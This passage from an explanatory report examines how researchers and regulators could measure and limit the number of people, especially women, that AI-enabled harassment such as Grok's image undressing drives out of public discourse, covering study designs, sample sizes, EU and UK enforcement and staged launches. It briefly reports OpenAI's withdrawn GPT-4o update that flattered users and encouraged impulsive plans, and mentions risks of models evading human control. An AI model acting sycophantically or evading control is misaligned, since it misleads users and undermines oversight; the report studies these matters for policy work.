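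People may also react before the official start date. Google gave its AI search summaries to American users in May 2024 and expanded them to other countries in August. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026), a study of Reddit, used August as its main start date, so its "before" period included about two and a half months in which Americans already had the summaries. Repeating the analysis with a May start date gave a smaller effect in the same direction. Some women may take down their photos when they read that a nudification feature is planned, so the "before" period for such a feature should end before the announcement.

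### Rollouts and blocks so far

No published study seems to have used a rollout or a block to measure how many people AI-enabled harassment drove out of public discourse, but researchers have used both to study other effects of AI.

The closest precedent is a study of Change.org, a petition site that released an AI writing tool in the United States, Britain and Canada 11 weeks before releasing it in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) used 1.5 million petitions and followed a main plan published in advance. Before the release, petitions in Australia and the other countries followed similar trends. Afterwards, petitions written with access to the tool were more alike and about 49% longer, but participation didn't clearly change. The share that got at least one comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage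 points, with a margin of error of nearly 4 points.

Two of their decisions would also suit a study of harassment. They measured the effect of having access to the tool, because they couldn't reliably tell who had used it. They also left out 26 weeks when the company was testing the tool on an unknown share of users.

Other researchers have compared places with and without access to ChatGPT. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared programmers in Italy during the country's ChatGPT ban with programmers in France and Portugal. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023) compared Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers, with its Russian and Chinese counterparts and two mathematics sites. Posts on Stack Overflow fell by about 16% relative to the others after ChatGPT's launch.

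Ibrahim and Zaki object that a comparison with other websites can't rule out causes that affected only Stack Overflow. This objection applies mainly to sudden changes, because del Rio-Chanona and colleagues allowed each site its own steady trend. On Reddit, Ibrahim and Zaki found no fall in requests for advice and could rule out a fall larger than 3.4%. Both results could be right, since programmers may have switched to ChatGPT sooner than people with legal or medical questions.

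Posts on Stack Overflow may have fallen because programmers could get answers elsewhere, without anyone being frightened away. A chatbot might reduce women's posts for the same harmless reason. Comparing women's posts with men's would correct for this only if both sexes switched to the chatbot at the same rate.

The blocks on Grok in January 2026 are a poor opportunity to measure exit because they were brief and incomplete. Indonesia announced its block on January 10 and Malaysia the next day, according to Fortune (2026). ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reported on January 26 that Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines had all restored access, but RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026) reported on February 1 that Indonesia was still about to. Either way, the blocks lasted about three weeks at most. Chisom's *Grok AI Still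 Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* also cites reports that Indonesia's block covered only the Grok app and not the website.

X was also restricting Grok's public account everywhere during the same days, which left only a small difference in exposure between Malaysia and, say, Thailand. Even a careful study would therefore probably find no effect.

According to SpaceDaily, X later said it would block the feature in countries where such images are illegal, but it wasn't immediately clear which countries those were. A company that wanted outsiders to measure the effect could publish a list of countries, products and dates. It could also use a lottery to decide which regions get a feature first, removing most doubts about whether the regions were comparable.

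### How many people it takes

To compare two shares, a researcher needs roughly this many people in each arm, meaning each of the groups being compared:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares still posting. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a fall from 90% to 89%:

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0979) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 14,700

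Detecting the difference between 88% and 84% in the worked example would take only about 1,200 women in each arm. Detecting a difference half as large would take roughly four times as many, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference.

A triple difference needs more people because the men's figures have sampling error too. Detecting a 1-point effect would take about 28,800 people in each of the four groups, even if the researcher knew the starting shares exactly.

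The formula also assumes that each woman decides independently. In practice, one woman's departure may persuade her friends to leave. If the women come in clusters of m people, the researcher should multiply the sample by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ measures how alike people in the same cluster are, from 0 to 1. With clusters of 50 friends and a ρ of only 0.02, the multiplier is 1.98, and 14,700 women become about 29,100.

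Adding women doesn't help if the study covers only two countries, because a scandal in one of them could affect a million women at once. Ibrahim and Zaki had a milder form of this problem. They had counts of every post, but with only 26 advice communities they could reliably detect only declines of about 14% or more. (They could rule out a fall larger than 3.4% because their estimate happened to be a rise of 5.1%.) A study of exit would do better with 40 regions than with two countries, even if it followed the same number of women.

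### Groups too small for the formula

Many of the people at greatest risk belong to small groups. Suppose 300 reporters cover a subject that attracts harassment, and half of them live where a new feature is available. With 150 people in each arm, the smallest fall a researcher could reliably detect in the share who stay would be from 90% to about 78%. The feature could drive out a dozen reporters without producing a significant result.

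A panel can give a more precise estimate from the same 300 people. The researcher recruits them before the launch, records how often each one posts and contacts them every month, including those who have stopped posting. People who posted a lot last month tend to post a lot this month, so adjusting for earlier posting reduces the number of people needed. If the correlation between the two months' post counts is r, the required sample shrinks to about 1 − r² of its original size, or 36% when r is 0.8. This adjustment works better for the number of posts than for rare events such as closing an account.

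Interviews with leavers can help establish why they left. A researcher could ask each leaver for a dated account of the weeks before she stopped and check it against the messages she received. If she resigned on May 3 and the first fake image appeared on May 10, the image can't have been the reason. The researcher should also interview people who were attacked and stayed, and people who left without an attack. If leavers say they were tired and underpaid, the researcher won't know whether those who stayed were just as tired without interviewing them too.

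Interviews with a dozen reporters can't give a reliable rate of departure. But if nine of them describe receiving the same kind of fake, and the dates fit, their accounts are stronger evidence than a statistically insignificant result from the formula. Such a result doesn't prove that the feature was harmless.

### Several models and one departure

Even a perfect estimate of how many women left public discourse because of AI-made images wouldn't show which company's model was responsible. Attackers may use one model to write messages, another to make images and a third company's website to share them. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) identifies 11 kinds of technology that help people make, spread or profit from AI-generated intimate images.

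The number of files an AI system generates doesn't show how many people it drives out of public discourse. According to Begeek's *Grok* (2026), the company Resemble AI linked Grok to 87% of the AI-generated files in its tally of deepfake attacks from early 2026. But the tally covered 821 attacks, and a single attack can involve thousands of files. One convincing video from a little-known tool might also drive out more people than 1,000 bikini pictures.

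Attackers can also switch tools. In spring 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a bill against sharing intimate images without consent, and a week later MrDeepfakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes, shut down. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) used trends in other kinds of pornography to estimate how much deepfake activity three other sites would have had without these events. Actual activity was higher on all three. On one site it had started rising before the bill passed, so the events can't explain all of the increase there. Still, closing the best-known source didn't stop people from making or requesting deepfakes.

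This makes it hard to divide responsibility. Suppose models A and B together drive out 100 women. If only A existed, 90 would leave, and if only B existed, 70 would, because most attackers would use whichever model they could get. Removing A would therefore prevent 30 departures, and removing B would prevent 10. Each company could truthfully say that most of the 100 would have left without its model, and if each were held responsible only for the departures that removing its model would prevent, 60 would be attributed to neither.

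The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory, avoids this by averaging each model's effect over the possible orders in which the models arrive. A adds 90 departures if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, for an average of 60. B adds 70 if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, for an average of 40, so the two averages add up to 100.

The calculation is easy, but nobody knows how many women would leave public discourse if only one model existed. A staggered release of model A gives part of the answer by showing how many more women leave when A becomes available in a place that already has model B. That increase is probably the most useful figure for judging A. Researchers who can also estimate the combined effect of all such models should publish both figures, so that a small number for each company doesn't hide a large total.

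Companies could help by keeping records that let an investigator check whether their model made a particular image. This is harder for text, because even a chatbot's maker may be unable to recognise a letter it wrote if someone edits it before sending it to a reporter's editor.

### Counting a group without exposing it

The formula requires knowing who is a woman, and most networks don't publish their users' gender. A researcher could have a model guess it from profile photos. Fontana and colleagues had a model classify the people in Grok's images as feminine, masculine or androgynous in appearance, and it matched human judgement 99.5% of the time. But many people use a cartoon or a picture of their dog as their profile photo, and looks don't reliably reveal someone's religion, sexuality or opinions.

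Wrong guesses about gender shrink the estimate. In the worked example, if 10% of the people labelled as women are men and 10% of those labelled as men are women, the measured effect is −3.6 for the group labelled as women and −0.4 for the group labelled as men. The triple difference is then −3.2 instead of −4.

A correct guess can be more dangerous than a wrong one. A file of gay teenagers who stopped posting after an attack would show harassers whom to attack and which attacks worked. Ibrahim and Zaki chose not to collect individual posting histories because their sample included communities for grief and abuse survivors, and someone might have used the histories to identify members. This protected the members, but it also prevented the researchers from telling whether particular members had left.

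For many groups, the best solution is to avoid guessing who belongs to them. Candidates, elected officials and accredited journalists already appear on public lists, and panel members can say which groups they belong to. For larger groups, a platform could count internally and publish only totals.

Totals can still expose people if the group is small. If a network reports that four of the five trans councillors in a county have stopped posting, people there will know who they are. *Differential privacy* reduces this risk by adding random noise to each total, so that including any one person barely changes the published number. If the noise changes a count by 10 people on average, the percentage shifts by less than 0.1 points among 14,700 women but by 20 points in a group of 50, which would make the smaller group's figure useless. Interviews with people who agree to take part are a better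 choice for such groups.

### What outsiders can see

Fontana and colleagues set up ten accounts that checked Grok's public replies at random times. They needed accounts because X required a login for this data, and they used several because X would have been more likely to limit or block a single one. Together, the accounts collected about 60,000 conversations a day. The method works well for recording what a chatbot posts in public, but it can't show who saw an image, wrote a reply and deleted it, or locked their account afterward.

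Public records also disappear. Of the 51,477 conversations with a Grok image, 1,436 had images that Fontana and colleagues could no longer retrieve, probably because users or X had removed them. A woman who deletes her account may delete years of posts along with it. If a researcher starts collecting data a month after an attack, some of the people who left will be missing from the "before" figures as well.

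Researchers can lose less data to deletion by starting early and saving copies often. For *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions*, Yang and Xu (2025) monitored 165 government and media accounts on Weibo, a Chinese social network. They saved the top comments on each new post every five minutes for the first day, capturing many before censors could remove them.

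Researchers can ask panel members at the start for all their public accounts, so that they can tell people who stop posting from people who move to another network. They can then record separately whether someone has left one site, stopped posting everywhere or kept posting to a much smaller audience. People with secret accounts may not list them, and people who agree to be tracked this way may be less fearful than those who refuse.

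Only the platform has complete data, so ideally an independent auditor would run the published analysis on the platform's records and release the totals. The auditor could check those records against independently collected copies of a random sample of public accounts. If the records showed that 12% of women had stopped posting and the copies showed 16%, the difference would need an explanation.

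### Gaming the measure

A company that expects to be judged on exit could easily make itself look better in several ways. It could count anyone who logs in as active, which would hide people who still read but no longer post. It could make accounts harder to delete. Or it could launch a feature everywhere on the same day, leaving no comparison group.

AI-written posts could also hide departures if the measure counts posts instead of people. Ibrahim and Zaki checked for this on Reddit by running AI detectors on about 274,000 posts. The AI-written share rose by 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby communities. That difference would have had to be 5.1 points to hide even the smallest decline earlier researchers reported for Reddit. The detectors make mistakes, but the comparison cancels out any error that stays constant over time.

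Organised groups could also game the measure. Opponents of a company might agree to stop posting for a month and blame its model. If departures were counted through an online complaint form, 600 people could fake 600 departures. A random sample is harder to manipulate because the organisers don't know who is in it. If 300,000 women use a network and the researcher secretly follows a random 15,000 of them, adding 600 false departures to the sample would take about 12,000 participants.

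If 12,000 women do stop posting in protest, though, that is a boycott, not fraud, and the researcher should report it separately from departures caused by fear. Boycotters usually announce that they are leaving and keep talking elsewhere, as the MPs who left X did. Some frightened women may join a boycott because it lets them leave without admitting fear, so the two totals will never be exact.

Publishing the plan in advance prevents the company and its critics from later choosing a time window or definition that suits them. The names of the people in the sample should stay secret, and the auditor should work for neither side.

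### Safeguards that drive people out

A platform can reduce abuse and still lose the people it wants to protect. In April 2022, Weibo began showing which province each user was in, or which country if they were abroad. Officials had presented such labels as a safeguard against misinformation and foreign interference. Yang and Xu found that overseas users didn't comment any less. But on posts about a particular province, the average number of top comments from people in other provinces fell from 6.10 to 0.42. Replies insulting people for where they came from rose sharply.

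Yang and Xu conclude that users feared one another more than the state, because people commenting on their own province cut back less even though they had the most to fear from local officials. But they cut back less only in absolute numbers. The figure for local people fell from 1.85 to 0.15, and both groups fell by more than 90%. Better evidence is that local people soon started commenting again while outsiders mostly stayed away, and that the insults came almost entirely from people in different provinces.

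An AI company could make a similar mistake. Suppose it requires everyone who uses its image feature, or wants protection from it, to verify their identity. This might deter attackers, but a woman who posts anonymously because of a violent former husband might leave rather than give her name. A researcher who counted only departures after an attack would miss her departure and record the safeguard as a success.

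Comparing regions with different combinations of the feature and the safeguard would show both effects:

| | No identity check | Identity check |
|---|---|---|
| No image feature | 88% of women still posting | 86% |
| Image feature | 84% | 85% |

Without the check, the feature drives out 4% of women. With it, the feature drives out 1%, but the check itself drives out another 2%. The company could claim to have cut the harm by three-quarters, even though the total share of women driven out has fallen only from 4% to 3%.

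If the company introduced the check worldwide, the ordinary difference in differences would miss the women who left because of it. They would leave in both places, so the subtraction would cancel them out. In the original example, 2% of women stopped posting even where the feature was blocked. Some of them may have left because of a safeguard, so the researcher should ask them why.

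## Could a measure of exit inform a release decision?

A company could delay or withdraw an AI feature because it drives people out of public discourse, but no company seems to have done so yet. Laws and company policies list risks that can hold up a release, but few cover silencing, and none sets a limit on how many people a system may drive out.

### What European law requires before a launch

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as X, to assess the risks their services create. They must do this at least once a year and also "prior to deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The risks include harm to freedom of expression, harm to civic discourse and elections, and gender-based violence.

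Exit and self-censorship both fit on that list. In its second report on these risks, the European Board for Digital Services (2026), a group of national regulators, says that harassment of women in public life, including with deepfakes, can discourage speech. It adds that "individuals who experience abuse may engage in self-censorship or leave the platform entirely". The Board was relaying what platforms and campaign groups had reported, and its report isn't official compliance guidance.

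A platform must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds. It doesn't need approval to launch a feature, and the DSA sets no number of departures that would prevent a launch. The platform has to assess a feature in advance only if it decides that the feature is likely to have a critical impact. A platform that underestimates a feature's impact could skip the assessment that might have corrected its mistake.

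*From First to Second Iteration*, by the civil society groups Liberties and EPD, compared the risk reports that platforms published in November 2025 with the previous set. It found no substantive progress in how platforms deal with risks to civic discourse. One of its four benchmarks was whether a reader can assess how well a platform's countermeasures work. A count of departures, alongside the count for a comparison group, would make this assessment much easier.

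A stricter rule took effect on December 2, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Nobody may sell or use an AI system in the EU to make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers also can't put a system on the EU market without adequate safeguards against these images, such as abuse detection (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026).

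The ban on nudification can therefore block a release, but whether it applies depends on what a system makes and how well its provider safeguards it. A regulator doesn't have to show that any woman left public discourse, which makes the ban easier to enforce. The ban also doesn't cover the messages chatbot B wrote about the invented reporter, because none of them contained an intimate image.

Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU the day after the ban began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

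### Two slow cases over Grok

The European Commission opened a case against X over Grok on January 26, 2026. It is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features, including the risk of gender-based violence, and whether X submitted a risk report before launching them, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission also asked X to produce an assessment of Grok's features, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*.

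None of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, as Vergnolle (2026) points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. That seems right, because the duty to assess new features means very little if a platform can leave out a chatbot that posts in its users' threads. The Commission had not yet decided the case when Vergnolle wrote on December 3.

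The British regulator Ofcom opened its own case on January 12. SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026) reports that Ofcom would examine whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the case was still open on October 14, but Ofcom had narrowed it to X's duties to protect people from illegal content, which includes intimate image abuse. Those duties don't cover a campaign of lawful messages that scares someone into silence.

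Other cases suggest that a ruling on Grok could take much longer. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024. More than two and a half years later, on December 3, it preliminarily found that Meta had not adequately assessed the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

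Ofcom can ask a court to restrict a service before an investigation ends, but in practice it needs about as much evidence as it would for a final order. Griffiths (2026), who runs Ofcom's online safety work, explained this in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee. He suggested that the committee consider a new power to make companies take interim action in urgent cases. Such a power would be useful if regulators rely on a measure of exit, because early estimates of exit will nearly always be uncertain.

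### Risks that can stop a model

Most AI developers don't run a large platform, so the DSA's duty to assess risks doesn't apply to them. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) does cover developers of the most capable models, if they sign it. Signatories agree not to release a model unless they judge its risks acceptable. They must always assess four risks and also look for others. The code's examples of other risks include those to freedom of expression and those from non-consensual intimate images.

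Several developers have also published frameworks that list which dangerous capabilities would make them hold a model back or add safeguards. The table shows the main risks in the 2025 versions. Companies revise these frameworks often, so later versions may differ.

| Document | Risks covered |
|---|---|
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
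| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI that automates AI research |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The same weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI that automates AI research; models that evade human control |
| xAI, August 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control |

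Harassment and silencing aren't on any of these lists. Harmful manipulation comes closest, but the code defines it as targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. A campaign that makes one local reporter quit would hardly qualify, and a thousand such campaigns might not either, since each would target a different reporter.

Developers have separate rules against harassment and test whether their models follow them. But they haven't promised to withhold a model if it drives more than a certain number of people out of public discourse. A capability threshold is also easier to write than one for exit, because a company can test in-house whether a model helps with a cyberattack. Gandhi and colleagues warn, though, that such tests have limited power to predict risk, which also depends on where and how people use the model.

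### An update that OpenAI withdrew

At least one company has withdrawn a model update because of how it behaved. OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on April 24, 2025, and started withdrawing it on April 28. The new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered users and also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its automated tests had looked good and that people in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched anyway.

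OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, based on indirect measures or testers' impressions, even when its trials with users looked good. This is a useful precedent for exit, which is also hard to measure before a launch.

But the people affected by sycophancy were using ChatGPT and could complain. The invented reporter was not using chatbot B, and the people who used it to attack her would have given it a thumbs-up. A trial that tracks users' satisfaction could therefore favour a version that is better at harassment.

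### Stopping a launch partway

The main objection to using exit in a release decision is that researchers can't count departures caused by a system that nobody outside the company has used yet. Exit therefore can't serve as a simple pass mark before launch, but the company could still launch in stages and stop if too many people leave.

Companies often start by giving a new feature to a random 1% of users. That works for measuring the effect on users, but not on targets. If 1% of X's users can undress anyone in a photo, every woman on X faces a small risk, so there is no unexposed group of women to compare with. A company that wants to measure exit has to divide up the potential targets instead, for instance by launching in some regions and not others.

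A platform could also do this by account. It could randomly choose half of the women who post photos, block the feature from editing their photos, and tell them so. After three months, it could compare how many women in each group were still posting. Attackers might turn to the unprotected women, which would exaggerate the difference. It would also be hard to justify ethically protecting only half of these women when the company could protect all who haven't agreed to let others edit their photos.

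The same problem affects a launch by region, but less so. Companies already launch features in some places first without asking anyone's permission, and a lottery only changes which places come first.

The company should publish its stopping rule before the first stage begins. If it checks the results five times and stops whenever they reach significance at the 5% level, a harmless feature has about a 14% chance of triggering the rule. Requiring significance at the 1% level at each check keeps that chance below 5%.

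Measuring exit takes too long for it to be the only trigger for restricting a feature. X restricted Grok's public account within about three weeks of the surge in requests to undress women, well before anyone could have measured three months of silence. A company could halt a feature based on faster signals, such as complaints from targets or the share of requests that ask for a sexualised image of someone else. If these signals don't prompt a halt during the first stage of release, the number of departures can help the company decide whether to expand the feature.

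### A decision with numbers

Suppose a company has launched an image feature in half of its test regions. An independent panel has decided that the feature may go to more regions only if it drives out less than 1% of women who post. In a country where a million women post, that limit is 10,000 women.

The company can make two mistakes. It can expand a feature whose effect is above the limit, or it can hold back one whose effect is below it. The panel puts the cost of wrongly expanding at 20 units, assuming that the company would notice within three months and withdraw the feature. It puts the cost of wrongly waiting another three months at 1 unit. If P is the chance that the true effect is above the limit, then on average

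cost of expanding = P × 20

cost of waiting = (1 − P) × 1

Expanding is cheaper when P is below 1 ÷ (1 + 20), or about 4.8%.

The first stage has 15,000 women in each arm. An estimated 0.5% of women leave because of the feature, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.2% to 1.2%. If the panel had no strong expectation beforehand, there is about a 7.7% chance that the true effect is above 1%. That is over 4.8%, so the company should wait. It then runs a second stage with four times as many women and regions, and gets the same estimate with half the uncertainty.

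| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Women in each arm | 15,000 | 60,000 |
| Estimated share driven out | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.2% to 1.2% | 0.2% to 0.8% |
| Chance that the true share is above 1% | 7.7% | 0.2% |
| Average cost of expanding | 1.53 | 0.04 |
| Average cost of waiting | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Decision | Wait | Expand |

A company that looked only at statistical significance could make the wrong decision at both stages. It would expand after the first because it found no significant harm, then stop after the second because it did.

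The answer depends heavily on the losses assigned to wrong decisions. If wrongly expanding counted as a loss of only 4 units, the cut-off for P would be 20%, and the company could expand after the first stage. The company therefore shouldn't set these losses itself, because it gains from the feature while the women who leave bear most of the harm.

The limit also needs defending, because the rule lets the company expand a feature that is probably driving women out. In a country where a million women post, a feature that drove out 0.5% of them would silence 5,000. The first stage of the trial would already have driven out about 75. Some people would reasonably say that no image feature is worth that. If they are right, the limit should be close to zero, and no trial of this size could show that the feature was safe enough. The company would then have to prevent the abuse instead of measuring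 its effects.

### Learning from the last model

Another reply to the objection is that few systems are entirely new. If a company has measured how many people an image feature drove out, it can use the result when deciding whether to launch the next version.

European regulators already expect platforms to learn from experience. In its preliminary findings on Meta, the European Commission complained that the risk of scam advertisements had stayed largely the same across Meta's first four annual risk reports. The Commission could make the same complaint about a platform where the same kind of abuse kept driving women away.

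Companies may replace their models faster than researchers can measure exit. If a new version comes out every two months, a three-month study of one version will end after the next is released. It therefore makes more sense to measure the effect of a feature, such as editing strangers' photos in public threads, because the feature may stay in place when the company replaces the model behind it. An estimate made with the old model is a reasonable starting point for the new one, unless the new model makes attacks much easier or more realistic.

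Survivorship bias can also make a new version look safer than it is. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 women are easily frightened away, and the first version drives out 60 of them. Only 40 of the 100 remain when the second version arrives, and if it is equally harmful, it will drive out 24 of them. The company would see departures fall from 6% to about 2.6% of the women posting, and might conclude that its new safeguards had worked. To avoid this mistake, it could also test both versions on new members, since the first version hasn't driven out the most vulnerable of them.

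### Tests that could predict exit

It would be better to predict exit before anyone leaves. A *surrogate measure* is one that researchers can take early and use in place of a later outcome. A test before release could be a surrogate for exit if models that did better on it went on to drive out fewer people.

Medical researchers have learned to be careful with surrogates, because a treatment can improve a measure that predicts death and still cause more deaths. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with more irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress them, but Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) reported in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* that 63 of 755 patients on two of these drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

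Toxicity scores could fail in the same way. They seem to predict something about exit, as the Wikipedia study by Smirnov and colleagues suggests, but a model with a lower score won't necessarily drive out fewer people. Even if a developer trained a model never to write an insult, harassers could use it to write polite lies to a reporter's editor.

To validate a test, researchers would need to do the following:

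1. Fix the test, including the version of any automated grader, and score each model before its release.
2. Measure how many people each model drives out after release, using a comparison group.
3. Check whether models with better scores drove out fewer people, including models that came out after the researchers designed the test.
4. Repeat the check from time to time, because developers may train their models to pass the test and attackers may change their methods.

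The sample size is the number of releases, not the number of people. If the correlation between test scores and exit were as strong as 0.7, researchers would need about 14 releases for an 80% chance of detecting it. At 0.5, they would need about 29. They would need more in practice, because each estimate of exit has a margin of error.

Nobody seems to have done this for toxicity scores, or measured exit for even one release. Researchers couldn't start now with Perspective API, because Jigsaw is about to shut it down. They would also have to choose a grader, since two of those Wan and colleagues compared disagreed about which of two models was more vulnerable.

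A more promising test would measure how much work a model saves an attacker. Testers could spend an hour harassing an invented person who has a fake employer and social media accounts. The score could be the number of usable messages they produce, with extra points if the model helps find the person's home address. For images, testers could use photos of colleagues who consent, as the Reuters reporters did with Grok. Such a test is closer to what frightens people than a count of rude words, but it would also need validation. It might predict exit well in one country and badly in another where the police take threats more seriously.

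Until a test has been through this process, a bad result should count for more than a good one. If a model will make a fake nude image of a colleague on request, the company should fix that before launch, even without a study of exit. If the model refuses, that rules out only one way it could be used to drive people out of public discourse.

### Models that nobody can recall

Withdrawing a feature works only if the developer still controls it. When a developer releases an *open-weight* model, anyone can download it and run it on their own computer, and the developer can't get the copies back.

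In the decision above, the loss from wrongly expanding was 20 units because the company could withdraw the feature after three months. If the harm continued at the same rate for five years, the loss would be 400 units, and the cut-off for P would fall from 4.8% to about 0.25%. The second-stage result of 0.21% would only just pass.

A developer could run the staged launch on its own servers first and publish the weights later. But the hosted version would probably have filters that people can remove from a downloaded copy, so the trial would understate the harm. The developer can partly test for this by removing the filters and repeating the tests that don't involve the public.

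Large companies may not be the main problem for some kinds of abuse. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched about 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, or about one in six women members. Most of these links were indirect, such as a page that showed a member's biography next to a nudification tool. Sexualised fakes of eight members, all women, were online at the time. According to Shultz and colleagues, most of the harm is on small sites, often based outside the EU, while the strongest legal duties apply only to the largest platforms.

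They want the EU's ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models, and they want regulators to judge success by how much abuse they prevent rather than how much platforms take down. A measure of exit would suit that aim, but a release decision at OpenAI or Google wouldn't stop a site that runs a model someone downloaded two years ago. The measure could still show whether closing such sites, or cutting off their payments, keeps more women in politics.

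### Who has the evidence

A stopping rule also needs someone who can see both the attack and the departure. Musk's companies could in principle see both in Grok's case, because they run the chatbot and the social network. The maker of chatbot B would see only a few hundred people asking for letters and posts. The social network would see the reporter close her account, and her newspaper would have the complaints. None of them could tell from its own records that B had driven her out.

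European law divides responsibility along similar lines. The DSA makes large platforms assess harm to civic discourse, and the ban on nudification applies to whoever provides or uses the AI system. A developer could run the tests before release and platforms could count departures afterwards, but they would have to share their results. A platform might not want to, since the figures could be evidence that its poor moderation drove people away. Regulators would probably have to require sharing, or appoint an auditor who could see both sets of records.

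The platform and the developer could each blame the other when people are driven out. The same model may drive out very few people if a platform removes fakes within an hour, so the developer could fairly object to losing a product because another company was slow. But a developer that knows most platforms are slow should account for that before launch, as a carmaker accounts for bad roads.

### Whose silence should count

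People will also disagree about which departures count as harm. Someone who leaves X because moderators keep deleting his threats has also stopped speaking there, but few people would want a company to drop a safeguard to keep him. A politician who quits after fierce but lawful criticism is a harder case. The European Board for Digital Services warns that harm to civic discourse is not a "catch-all category" for speech that makes debate unpleasant, and that people have to tolerate opposing views.

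A company could count only departures that follow threats, sexualised fakes, false stories or coordinated campaigns, whatever the target's politics. Some cases would still be disputed, because people disagree about when many separate critics count as a coordinated campaign. An outside panel could judge a random sample of cases without knowing the target's party, and publish how often its members disagreed.

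An average can also hide the people most at risk. Suppose a million women use a platform and 10,000 of them are journalists. If a feature drives out a tenth of the journalists and nobody else, 1,000 women have left, or 0.1% of the total. The feature would pass a 1% limit. Separate limits for groups that attackers often target would catch this, as long as the groups are large enough to measure.

A company that cared only about keeping targets of harassment in public life could also silence other people. It could stop its chatbot from writing anything critical about a named politician, which might persuade a few councillors to stay in office. But this would stop thousands of residents from getting help with complaints about those councillors, and some would give up. The Board lists both excessive moderation and harassment as risks to free expression. Any trial of a safeguard should therefore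 count the residents who stop speaking as well as the councillors who stay.
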